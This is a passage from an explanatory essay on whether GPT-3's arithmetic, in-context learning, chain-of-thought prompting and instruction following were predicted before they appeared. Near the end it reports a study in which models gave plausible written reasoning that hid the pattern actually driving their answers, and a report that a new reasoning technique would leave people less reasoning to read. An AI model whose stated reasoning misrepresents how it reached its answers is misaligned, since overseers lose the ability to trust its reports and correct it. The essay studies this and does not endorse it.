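With fifty examples, a fiftyfold increase in size from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the score by only 10 points. The next step, not quite a doubling, added 44. The last step added another 44 but was a more than thirteenfold increase, so the rise per doubling was steepest between 6.7 and 13 billion. For three-digit sums nearly all of the gain came between 13 and 175 billion, but since the team trained no model of a size in between, nobody can tell from these results whether the score leapt or climbed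 steadily. (Some researchers attribute such jumps partly to the all-or-nothing scoring.)

The table also shows that models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters did better with one example than with fifty. The reason is unclear, but it means that the size at which a model "can add" depends partly on the prompt. If the standard is getting half the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model could add when it was given an example but not when it was given none. A precise forecast of the threshold would therefore have had to specify the prompt.

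To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, its developers searched the training text for the three-digit problems in two common formats. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting a calculation. The search would have missed sums in other forms, such as a diet plan that adds up calories. A system that had only memorised how to add single digits would also fail to carry, but it would get many two-digit sums wrong, and GPT-3 got all of them right. Its accuracy fell quickly on harder problems, to about 25% with four digits, 10% with five digits and 29% when multiplying two-digit numbers.

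Nobody could have predicted the order in which abilities appeared by considering what people find easy. The essay *gpt-4 prediction* makes this point, noting that GPT-3 needed more scale for simple arithmetic than for skilled translation. Brown and colleagues' results support this. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 33 BLEU translating from Romanian into English, not far below the largest model's 39.5, but got fewer than one in ten two-digit sums right.

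The team wrote the arithmetic problems to test reasoning "on the fly", so they had some idea of the kind of ability to look for. But the paper contains no prior estimate of how any model would score on them, or of the model size at which scores would rise.

### What still failed

GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, no better than guessing (50%), and the team tried several other wordings without success. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller models all scored about 33%, which is chance, but the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system on the hardest set of questions. GPT-3 also scored far below fine-tuned systems on reading passages from school English exams, and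 it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

Brown and colleagues noticed that several of these tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. They suggested that a model which reads only from left to right may be poorly suited to this, because it can't go back over the first piece after reading the second. If so, more scale might not have been the best remedy. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they could not have predicted the weakness at comparison from their hypothesis about scale.

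GPT-3 did even worse at restoring words spelled backwards, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects". It succeeded less than 1% of the time, even when given a hundred examples. One possible reason is that it processes text as tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, not as individual letters. But this was true for every word puzzle in the set, and GPT-3 still solved about 40% of anagrams in which the first two and last two letters stayed in place. A developer who knew about the token problem might well have predicted failure on both tasks.

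### What outsiders expected

An outsider wrote a forecast of GPT-3 on 21 March 2019, about five weeks after GPT-2 appeared, and scored it after the GPT-3 paper came out. He was right that the model would appear in 2020 but wrong that the public would not hear of it until 2021. He predicted between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. He expected about 400 gigabytes of training text, and the main source came to 570 gigabytes after filtering. He also expected the model to be trained on pictures, but it was not.

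On abilities, he predicted that GPT-3 would translate, draw pictures from text and describe pictures in text, at about 70% of human performance. He marked the picture predictions as false. Several months later, OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 trained on both images and text, so he had foreseen the direction of the research but named the wrong model. He didn't list arithmetic or learning from examples. This is only one person's forecast, and his range for the size was wide, but without inside knowledge he predicted scale well and abilities much less well.

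On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3's abilities and likely effects. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants found it remarkable that such abilities emerge merely from more parameters and more training text. One participant said that the growth in ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". But the paper also reports the view that nobody could anticipate all of GPT-3's behaviours, because the model accepts any text as input.

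These statements are consistent if the first is about the direction of progress and the second about particular abilities. Deep Ganguli, who co-wrote the report, later helped to develop this contrast into the 2022 thesis that a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. The report is weak evidence of earlier expectations. The participants were speaking five months after the GPT-3 paper, and the meeting's rules kept them anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the person who saw a law of physics had helped to build the model. The report is more useful as a forecast, because several participants expected models much larger than GPT-3 to learn more advanced skills from a few examples.

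### Was in-context learning unanticipated?

The strongest denial of foresight comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives in-context learning as its example of surprising emergence from scale. It says the increase from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion made this property possible, though it was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

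OpenAI trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 only to predict text, and no part of the training rewarded them for using examples in a prompt.

The second half of the claim is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 paper. Bommasani and colleagues define in-context learning as adapting a model to a task simply by giving it a prompt, a natural-language description of the task. By this definition GPT-2 already showed it in 2019, when "TL;DR:" made it summarise. GPT-2 also meets a narrower definition, in which the prompt has to contain worked examples, because its translation prompts contained them. Radford and colleagues had also written that a model with sufficient capacity would begin to infer tasks from text and perform them. They wrote this well over a year before GPT-3's results, though possibly after GPT-2's.

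Bommasani and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if "anticipated" refers to how well few-shot learning would work. The GPT-2 paper speculates only that a model with "sufficient capacity" will "begin to learn" to perform tasks, and it gives no figure for that capacity. Its scores were mostly dismal, and nothing in it implies that a larger model would set a record on TriviaQA from 64 examples in a prompt, or add three-digit numbers. Bommasani and colleagues may also have meant the wider field rather than OpenAI, and the article by Bisk and colleagues shows that at least some researchers expected little from further scale.

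The team foresaw the direction of progress and the kind of ability that would emerge, and by 2019 it was using the method in a basic form. It did not foresee the threshold at which the method would become useful, or most of the specific abilities. Anyone who read the GPT-2 paper closely could have seen a weak form of in-context learning more than a year before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The step from weak to useful can be quick. Stanford CRFM's commentary *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) gives a range of six months to five years for a new ability to go from nascent to ubiquitous.

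### Why a text predictor can learn from examples

The GPT-2 team argued that inferring the task helps a model predict text. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized a version of this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" assumes that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual form of a short biography, which goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the preceding text. A prompt might then read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Ordinary documents don't jump from person to person like this, but the lines share a concept, and a model that infers it will continue with "Polish".

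In symbols, the model's prediction is an average over all possible concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example shifts the weight given to each concept. Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of 1%, and every example is four times as likely under it as under the alternatives. After five examples, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, from 1:99 to about 10:1. After ten examples they are more than 10,000:1, and the model predicts almost as if someone had told it the task.

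The unnatural jumps between examples are the difficult part of the proof, because they too can be more likely under one concept than another, which can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues showed that the model still infers the right concept, given enough examples, if the information each example provides about the concept outweighs the error the jumps introduce. When the concepts are too similar for this, longer examples still reduce the error. The text of the questions therefore helps, in addition to the answers, which fits the finding that worked examples can help even when their answers are wrong.

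They tested the idea on a small artificial dataset built from such concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both learned from prompts, and both did better with more or longer examples. When the researchers removed the hidden concepts from the training text, in-context learning got much worse, which suggests that it depends more on the structure of the text than on the design of the network.

The theory assumes that the training text contains the right concept, so it describes how a model recognises a task, not how it could learn an entirely new one. It also assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly, which leaves no role for model size. Yet in the experiments, larger models learned more from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Brown and colleagues had expected in-context learning to improve with scale partly because the loss would fall. If the result from artificial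 data also holds for real text, which is uncertain, their forecast was right but the loss was only part of the reason.

Later researchers have extended the account and disputed it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of explanations, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation and describes several successors. One drops the most restrictive assumptions and shows that the error is at most about log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture that generates the text and τ is the length of the prompt. Doubling the prompt's length would halve this limit, while doubling the number of components would raise it only slightly. Other work in the survey found that transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on types of function not in their training, which goes further than recognising a familiar task.

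*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) examines whether large language models behave like Bayesian predictors on real tasks. It uses martingales, quantities that may go up or down but stay the same on average. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should have this property, so adding imagined examples drawn from those forecasts should not change the next forecast on average. Researchers can check this without knowing what happens inside the network.

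The results so far conflict. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Dalal and Misra consider in-context learning consistent with Bayesian learning, while others argue that what language models do is not Bayesian. *AutoElicit* tests each task separately, comparing a model's predictions before and after it sees examples, and gives no general verdict. That may be the more sensible approach, given that Brown and colleagues already suspected in 2020 that a model recognises some tasks and learns others.

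## Chain-of-thought reasoning

When GPT-3 had to answer immediately, it could add two-digit numbers but usually failed to multiply them. Most people need to write down partial results to multiply 48 by 76, and language models also do much better on such problems when they first write out their intermediate steps, or chain of thought.

People who disagree about whether anyone foresaw this are often talking about different findings:

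- Models trained on worked solutions do better than models trained on answers alone. Researchers reported versions of this from 2017 to 2021.
- A model that nobody has trained for the purpose will work in steps if the prompt leads it to. Users of GPT-3 found this in July 2020.
- Prompting for steps helps large models far more than small ones, which it can even make worse. Google researchers showed this in January 2022.

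Someone could easily have expected the first without expecting the other two.

### Training on worked solutions

In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five possible answers and a written explanation of the right one. They argued that it is very hard for a network to discover a long series of operations from questions and answers alone, and that a written explanation helps by providing intermediate steps. Their system chose the right answer 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

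This is the argument for chains of thought, made three years before GPT-3. But the explanations weren't enough by themselves. A standard network trained to write them scored about 21%, barely better than guessing. The successful system had extra components that turned each explanation into a hidden program, with instructions for copying numbers and doing arithmetic.

The evidence was still mixed in March 2021, when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a collection of competition problems with full solutions. Training on the solutions helped their models somewhat, but accuracy fell when the models wrote their own solutions before answering. Most of these models were about the size of GPT-2. A reader could reasonably have concluded that having models write out their steps was not worth pursuing.

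Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published clearer results that October. They wrote 8,500 primary-school word problems, known as GSM8K, that take two to eight steps to solve. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. They also trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct, and used it to pick the best of 100 attempts. With the verifier, the largest GPT-3 solved 55%, nearly twice as many as with fine-tuning alone. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

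Cobbe and colleagues also extrapolated the trend for fine-tuning without a verifier and estimated, naively as they put it, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They gave this figure as a reason to look for better methods. Five months later, a model with 540 billion parameters solved 74% without any fine-tuning on these problems.

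In late November 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google published *Show Your Work*, which called a model's written intermediate steps a scratchpad. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. On these longer numbers, models of every size failed when they gave the sum directly, while the larger models often succeeded with a scratchpad. In another test, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials. After fine-tuning, it got 32% right without a scratchpad and 51% with one. With no fine-tuning and only a few worked examples in the prompt, it got 9% right without a scratchpad and 20% with one. Prompting the model with worked scratchpads was essentially chain-of-thought prompting, two months before the paper that made the technique famous.

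### What GPT-3's users found in July 2020

By then, users of GPT-3 had known the technique for well over a year. OpenAI began giving outsiders limited access to the model in June 2020. In July, the text adventure game AI Dungeon offered paying players Dragon, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on adventure stories. In *NN Inner Monologue*, the essayist Gwern writes that early users of GPT-3 and Dragon found that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, but could solve them if a fictional character talked through the problem step by step.

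In the best-known case, the character was Holo, a wolf girl from an anime series, and the players were posting on the anonymous forum 4chan. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of sources, includes three items from such threads and two tweets of 17 July 2020 by a user named kleptid. Alex Reisner retold the story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of Reisner's article, one poster reasoned that a model made from human language has to be addressed like a person before it will answer sensibly. The poster was explaining something the players had already seen, not forecasting it.

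Others tried something similar on purpose. That summer Zach Robertson, now a doctoral student at Stanford, described on the forum LessWrong how he got GPT-3 to sum a list of numbers. Using AI Dungeon, he first asked the model how to do this recursively, and it generated steps. He then ran two separate sessions, one to return the first number in the list and the other to keep a running total. This worked after two retries, though the model struggled with larger sums and seemed to only partly learn how to carry. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and said he had nearly given up several times while looking for the right prompts.

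A user named blixt took a simpler approach in a 2020 forum comment. The prompt contained a few questions whose answers began with a thought in brackets, and GPT-3 followed this pattern. When asked why Bill Gates became the first president of the United States, it first wrote in brackets that George Washington had been the first president, then answered that Gates wasn't president. Another user objected that a model can make up reasons just as it makes up answers. A third user replied that reasons written first can at least influence the answer, and suggested comparing accuracy with the reasons placed before and after the answer. Google's researchers made this comparison in their 2022 paper.

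None of this was a controlled experiment. AI Dungeon's players could undo a bad reply with one click, and the saved transcript didn't show that they had. Several people who tried to repeat Robertson's results got much worse ones. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a series of correct intermediate results, and users found the effect through different interfaces and with different kinds of prompt. The posts are good evidence that the ability existed in July 2020 and that some people knew of it, but they don't show how large the effect was or which models had it.

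Who was first depends on the finding. Ling and colleagues have a strong claim to being the first to train models on written reasoning steps. AI Dungeon's players were probably the first to prompt for such steps, though an earlier user may have done so without posting about it. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell discussed the same idea in a paper on prompting and proposed opening an answer with a sentence about splitting the problem into steps. Google's researchers gave the technique the name still used today and were the first to measure it properly across many tasks and model sizes.

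### The experiments of Wei and colleagues

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. They compared standard few-shot prompts, in which each example consisted of a question and its answer, with prompts that were otherwise the same but included a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. They wrote the examples by hand and used the same eight for most of the arithmetic tests. The models received no further training.

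In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with the standard prompt. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

These are some of their scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
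| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google's models. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, so the PaLM scores come from a later version of the paper. Given eight examples, the largest PaLM narrowly beat the 55% that OpenAI had reached with thousands of examples, using fine-tuning and a verifier.

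The small models did slightly worse with reasoning steps than without. They produced fluent but illogical reasoning, then gave an answer that followed from it. Anyone who tried the technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it. Model size may also be part of why steps lowered accuracy in the MATH paper.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps only at around 100 billion parameters, and Gwern puts the threshold above 80 billion. Their own table doesn't really support a figure that exact. PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion, whereas LaMDA's only doubled at 137 billion, and from a lower base. Size was clearly important, but so was how Google or OpenAI had trained the model. (The GPT-3 models in the table were also later versions that had probably had further training in following instructions, unlike those that AI Dungeon's players used.)

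The team ran three checks on LaMDA to find out which part of the chain mattered. When the examples contained only an equation before the answer, the score was 5.4%. When they contained a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether the model simply benefited from more computation before answering, it was 6.4%. When the reasoning came after the answer, it was 6.1%. All three scores are close to the 6.5% for the standard prompt and well below the 14.3% for full reasoning. The improvement therefore depended on both the content of the steps and their placement before the answer.

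They also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had led to a correct answer and found the reasoning sound in all but two, though this can't prove that the model used that reasoning to reach its answers. Of 50 chains that had led to a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with a slip in arithmetic or one missing step.

The gain was largest on some artificial tasks. The largest PaLM model got 7.6% right without reasoning steps and 99.4% with them when it had to join the last letters of the two words in a name. On names with four words, its score rose from zero to 63%, although the examples in the prompt had only two. The method hardly helped on arithmetic problems that need a single operation, which PaLM already solved more than 90% of the time.

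In March 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, also at Google, improved the method by having the model write many chains for the same question and taking the most common final answer. Correct chains reach the same answer, while mistaken ones usually reach different answers. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from about 57% to 74%, the figure that exceeded the trend in Cobbe and colleagues' paper.

### "Let's think step by step"

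Wei and colleagues gave the model examples of chains of thought. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that one sentence could achieve much of the same effect without examples. They first put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. Then they gave it the question and its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the number that came next as its answer.

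"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" (2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions much more accurate. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems with several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Giving the model eight worked examples raised the scores further, to 93% and nearly 49%, so the examples helped but were not needed for a large gain.

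Their tests of other sentences on MultiArith are instructive:

| Sentence before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The single word "First," worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", probably because text that begins with it tends to continue in steps. The prompt only had to make that kind of text more likely, without describing how to reason. Irrelevant sentences had no such effect. Developers could have tried any of these prompts as soon as the model was trained.

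With the sentence added, accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from about 69% to 65%. In 2024 Zayne Sprague and colleagues analysed more than 100 papers and likewise found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, nearly all the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

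### Why writing steps helps

Gwern offers a simple model of the effect. Suppose that a problem takes n steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that one mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

p(correct) = pⁿ

With five steps at 90% each, the model succeeds 59% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds 95% of the time. For the shortest and longest problems in GSM8K, and for a five-step one, the rule gives:

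| Success per step | Two steps | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 6% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 92% |

Gwern argues that writing out the steps helps because it turns one hard task into several easy ones, which raises p, the chance of getting each step right. A modest increase in p has a large effect on long problems. Gwern suggests that a model answering directly might need to be more than ten times as large to get the same improvement. The rule also explains why small models gain little, because at 70% accuracy per step they fail at most long problems even when they write out the steps.

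The rule is only a rough approximation. It treats errors as independent, but a model that misreads the question will probably get several steps wrong. It also doesn't account for models correcting their own mistakes, which later models often do.

The rule doesn't explain why p should rise when the model writes a step down. Gwern, in *GPT 3*, gives a reason based on the transformer's design. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers before producing the next, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it answers. The top layers can pass their results back to the bottom layers only through the token that the model writes. If the model writes an intermediate result, it can read that result and use all 96 layers for the next step, so a problem that is too long for one pass may be easy over fifty passes.

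William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a version of this in 2023. A transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only a limited class of problems. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, that class excludes some simple problems that require many steps in sequence. If the transformer can first write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their proof shows what a transformer could do with the right parameters, but training might never find those parameters.

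Writing out steps is useful, yet GPT-3 didn't do it without prompting. Gwern speculates that people seldom show their working in ordinary text, so a model trained to imitate that text goes straight to the answer and guesses. A 2024 experiment by Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou is consistent with this. They asked models questions without any special prompt, but made them start their answers with the second most probable token, the third, and so on, instead of the most probable one. Some of the answers worked through the problem in steps, and these were more often correct. The models could already reason in steps, but the usual way of generating text concealed this.

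### Whether anyone predicted it

Gwern writes that the effect "was not predicted but discovered empirically after model release". This is a retrospective judgement, on a page that also discusses developments up to 2023. Gwern drew attention to the discovery early, and may find it more appealing as a surprise. The best test of the claim is to look for a prediction made before the model's release.

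The paper by Ling and colleagues is the most obvious candidate for a prediction of chain-of-thought reasoning. They foresaw that written steps would make it easier to learn to solve problems, and gave the right reason. But they trained a special system on 100,000 explanations, and nothing in their paper suggests that a general text predictor would produce such explanations on request. Gwern's directory includes the paper, so the claim that nobody predicted the effect presumably refers to prompting.

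A second candidate is amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. In this method, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the model then learns to imitate the combined result. Robertson took the word "amplify" in his title from this research. So at least some people at OpenAI expected that breaking problems into parts would let a model do more than it could in one go. But they proposed amplification as a way to train and supervise future systems, not as something to try in a GPT-3 prompt.

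People sometimes cite the Visible Thoughts Project as a third example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced it at the end of November 2021, in the same week as the scratchpad paper. MIRI wanted transcripts of text adventures, like those in AI Dungeon, with the author's written account of the thoughts behind each step of the story. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten transcripts, and expected each to have about 1,000 steps of about 300 words, most of them thoughts.

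MIRI mainly wanted to find out whether training on such data would make a model's reasoning easier for people to understand. But its director, Nate Soares, also wrote that he found it plausible that the training would make models more capable. This forecast has a known date and was a good one, since the strongest models a few years later did write out their thoughts. It was wrong about the method, because those models learned to do so mainly through reinforcement learning and not from transcripts written by paid authors. It also can't count as a prediction of the prompting effect, because AI Dungeon players had found that effect sixteen months earlier.

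Gwern's claim is fairly accurate for prompting. No document from before July 2020 seems to say that a pretrained model would solve more problems if prompted to write out its steps. The claim is wrong about chains of thought in general, because researchers had expected written steps to help since at least 2017. In terms of the five levels, they foresaw the kind of ability and half of the method. They did not foresee a threshold, and could hardly have done so while their models were too small to show the effect.

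The GPT-2 paper had argued, however, that a text predictor learns the tasks that people demonstrate in its training text, and the web contains many worked solutions. Researchers also knew that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. From these points, someone in 2019 might have guessed that a large model would do better at arithmetic if it wrote out its working. Brown and colleagues' arithmetic prompts included solved problems with answers but no working, which they could have added in an afternoon.

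Some users soon expected people to find abilities in GPT-3 that OpenAI's tests had missed, though they didn't predict chain-of-thought reasoning in particular. Gwern (2020) tweeted on 17 July, the same day as kleptid's posts, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Another blogger wrote that month, in the post *GPT-3* (2020), that if the model fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work.

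### Models trained to reason

After January 2022 developers knew about the ability, and they soon began to train for it. That March Eric Zelikman and colleagues published a method called STaR. A model writes chains of thought for many questions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the chains that end in the right answer, then repeat the process. Trained this way, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. GPT-3, about thirty times as large and fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73%.

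Reinforcement learning takes chain-of-thought reasoning further. A program scores each attempt by its final answer alone, so nobody has to write or judge the steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained this way on a large scale. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. OpenAI also published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

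In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its methods in more detail. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on human-written chains of thought. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. During training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME. Its chains of thought became much longer, and it more often stopped to reconsider an earlier step. DeepSeek's researchers called one such passage an "aha moment" for both the model and themselves.

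This foresight differed greatly from that of 2020 because the developers knew which ability they wanted and how they meant to get it, and they could measure progress towards it as they trained. But they didn't specify how the model should reason. In a review that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy calls this kind of training the major new stage of 2025 and writes that models "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

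It is still debatable how spontaneous this is. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both were allowed many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce after pretraining, much as a good prompt does. But the study tested the models and fairly short training runs of that time, and longer runs on harder problems may well teach a model something new.

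The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the steps in a chain of thought are ordinary text, which the model writes into a scratchpad before its final answer. They don't always show how the model reached that answer, though readers tend to assume they do. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that reasoning models are more accurate but says that their chains of thought aren't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them. MIRI had hoped for reasoning that people could read and trust, but developers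 have had more success in making models reason well than in making their reasoning transparent.

Developers may also come to depend less on written steps. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth. In the published versions, a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. This lets it do more operations in sequence without writing out steps, which avoids the limit that made chains of thought necessary. It also leaves people with less of the reasoning to read.

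## Instruction following

Users discovered chain-of-thought prompting in a model that OpenAI had already finished, whereas several groups of researchers deliberately trained models to follow instructions. They had stated this goal in print and worked towards it for years, so they can hardly have been surprised to achieve it. The results were less expected when it came to how large a model had to be and how far the ability carried over to requests unlike those in the training data.

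### Stating tasks in plain language

The idea of telling a model its task in ordinary words is older than GPT-2. In June 2018, McCann, Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published *The Natural Language Decathlon*, in which they turned ten tasks into questions about a text and trained one network on all of them. For translation, the text was an English sentence and the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" OpenAI took up the idea the next year in its GPT-2 paper, which described tasks as text.

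The Salesforce team wrote that a model trained this way could also take on "completely new tasks", because their descriptions would be related to ones it already knew. This is a fair description of instruction following, which no one demonstrated on a large scale until three years later.

Their own results supported it only modestly. The network trained on all ten tasks scored 572 points out of 1,000, slightly below the combined 586 of ten separately trained networks. Training on all the tasks together lowered the translation score from 25.5 to 13.7, but raised the score from 16 to 35 on a test that asked for kinds of facts absent from the training data. McCann and colleagues had the right idea about task descriptions, but they didn't start from a large pretrained language model, which turned out to be very important.

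### How pretrained models handled plain requests

Pretraining a large model wasn't enough to make it follow instructions either. In *The Turking Test* (October 2020), Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 written instructions, the easiest of which a schoolchild could follow. Some were adapted from those given to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Instruction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Write a true, a possibly true and a false caption for a photo, given its real caption | 0.4% |
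| Write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.2% |
| Write questions about the highlights of a news story | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as starting with a vowel | 3.5% |
| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| Write the nth letter of a sentence | 1.3% |

A program that always answered "the" would have got 6.4% of the word questions right. The letter task is a poor test of instruction following, since GPT-2 processes tokens rather than letters. Efrat and Levy also scored the model generously, keeping the best of the wordings they tried and ignoring anything it wrote after a correct answer.

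GPT-2's errors are more informative than its scores because they show that it was continuing the document. It often added more highlights to the news story, or more instructions to the ones it was given. Almost half of its responses to the news task contained "why" or "how" questions of a kind the instructions had forbidden.

Efrat and Levy had applied for access to GPT-3 in June and were still waiting, so they couldn't say whether a larger model would do better. They thought a larger model, or one trained on "instructional language", might succeed, but they also thought models might need some connection to the world beyond text.

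GPT-3 had the same problem. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a random web page. There is no reason to think a lower loss would fix this, since even a perfect predictor of web text would often follow a request with another request.

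### Training on many tasks phrased as instructions

In autumn 2021 two teams showed that fine-tuning could largely solve the problem. The first was at Google, and its lead members included Jason Wei, who would publish the chain-of-thought paper a few months later. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, called their model FLAN and their method instruction tuning. It works as follows:

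1. The team collected 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that state the task in words, for example "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a sentiment dataset also produced requests to write a film review.
3. They set one cluster aside and fine-tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on the others.
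4. They tested the model on the cluster they had set aside, then repeated the process for the next one.

Setting aside whole clusters of similar tasks is a strict test. When the researchers tested whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, they had excluded all datasets for that task from its fine-tuning. They had also excluded paraphrasing datasets, because the two tasks are similar. The pretraining text may well have contained such tasks, though, so they were not necessarily new to the model.

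With no examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. To check whether the instructions mattered, the team fine-tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the dataset's name before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on new tasks. Training on more task clusters generally improved the results, and the improvement hadn't levelled off when the team ran out of clusters.

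Instruction tuning helped little when the task already looked like ordinary text. On seven tests that mostly involve finishing a sentence or passage, FLAN beat the original model on only three. This fits the idea that pretrained models mainly had trouble recognising what they were being asked to do, since a half-finished sentence makes the task clear without an instruction.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models of different sizes and got an unexpected result. Instruction tuning clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on new tasks, but it made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. The researchers called this "thought-provoking" and suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model would have room to also learn how to follow instructions in general.

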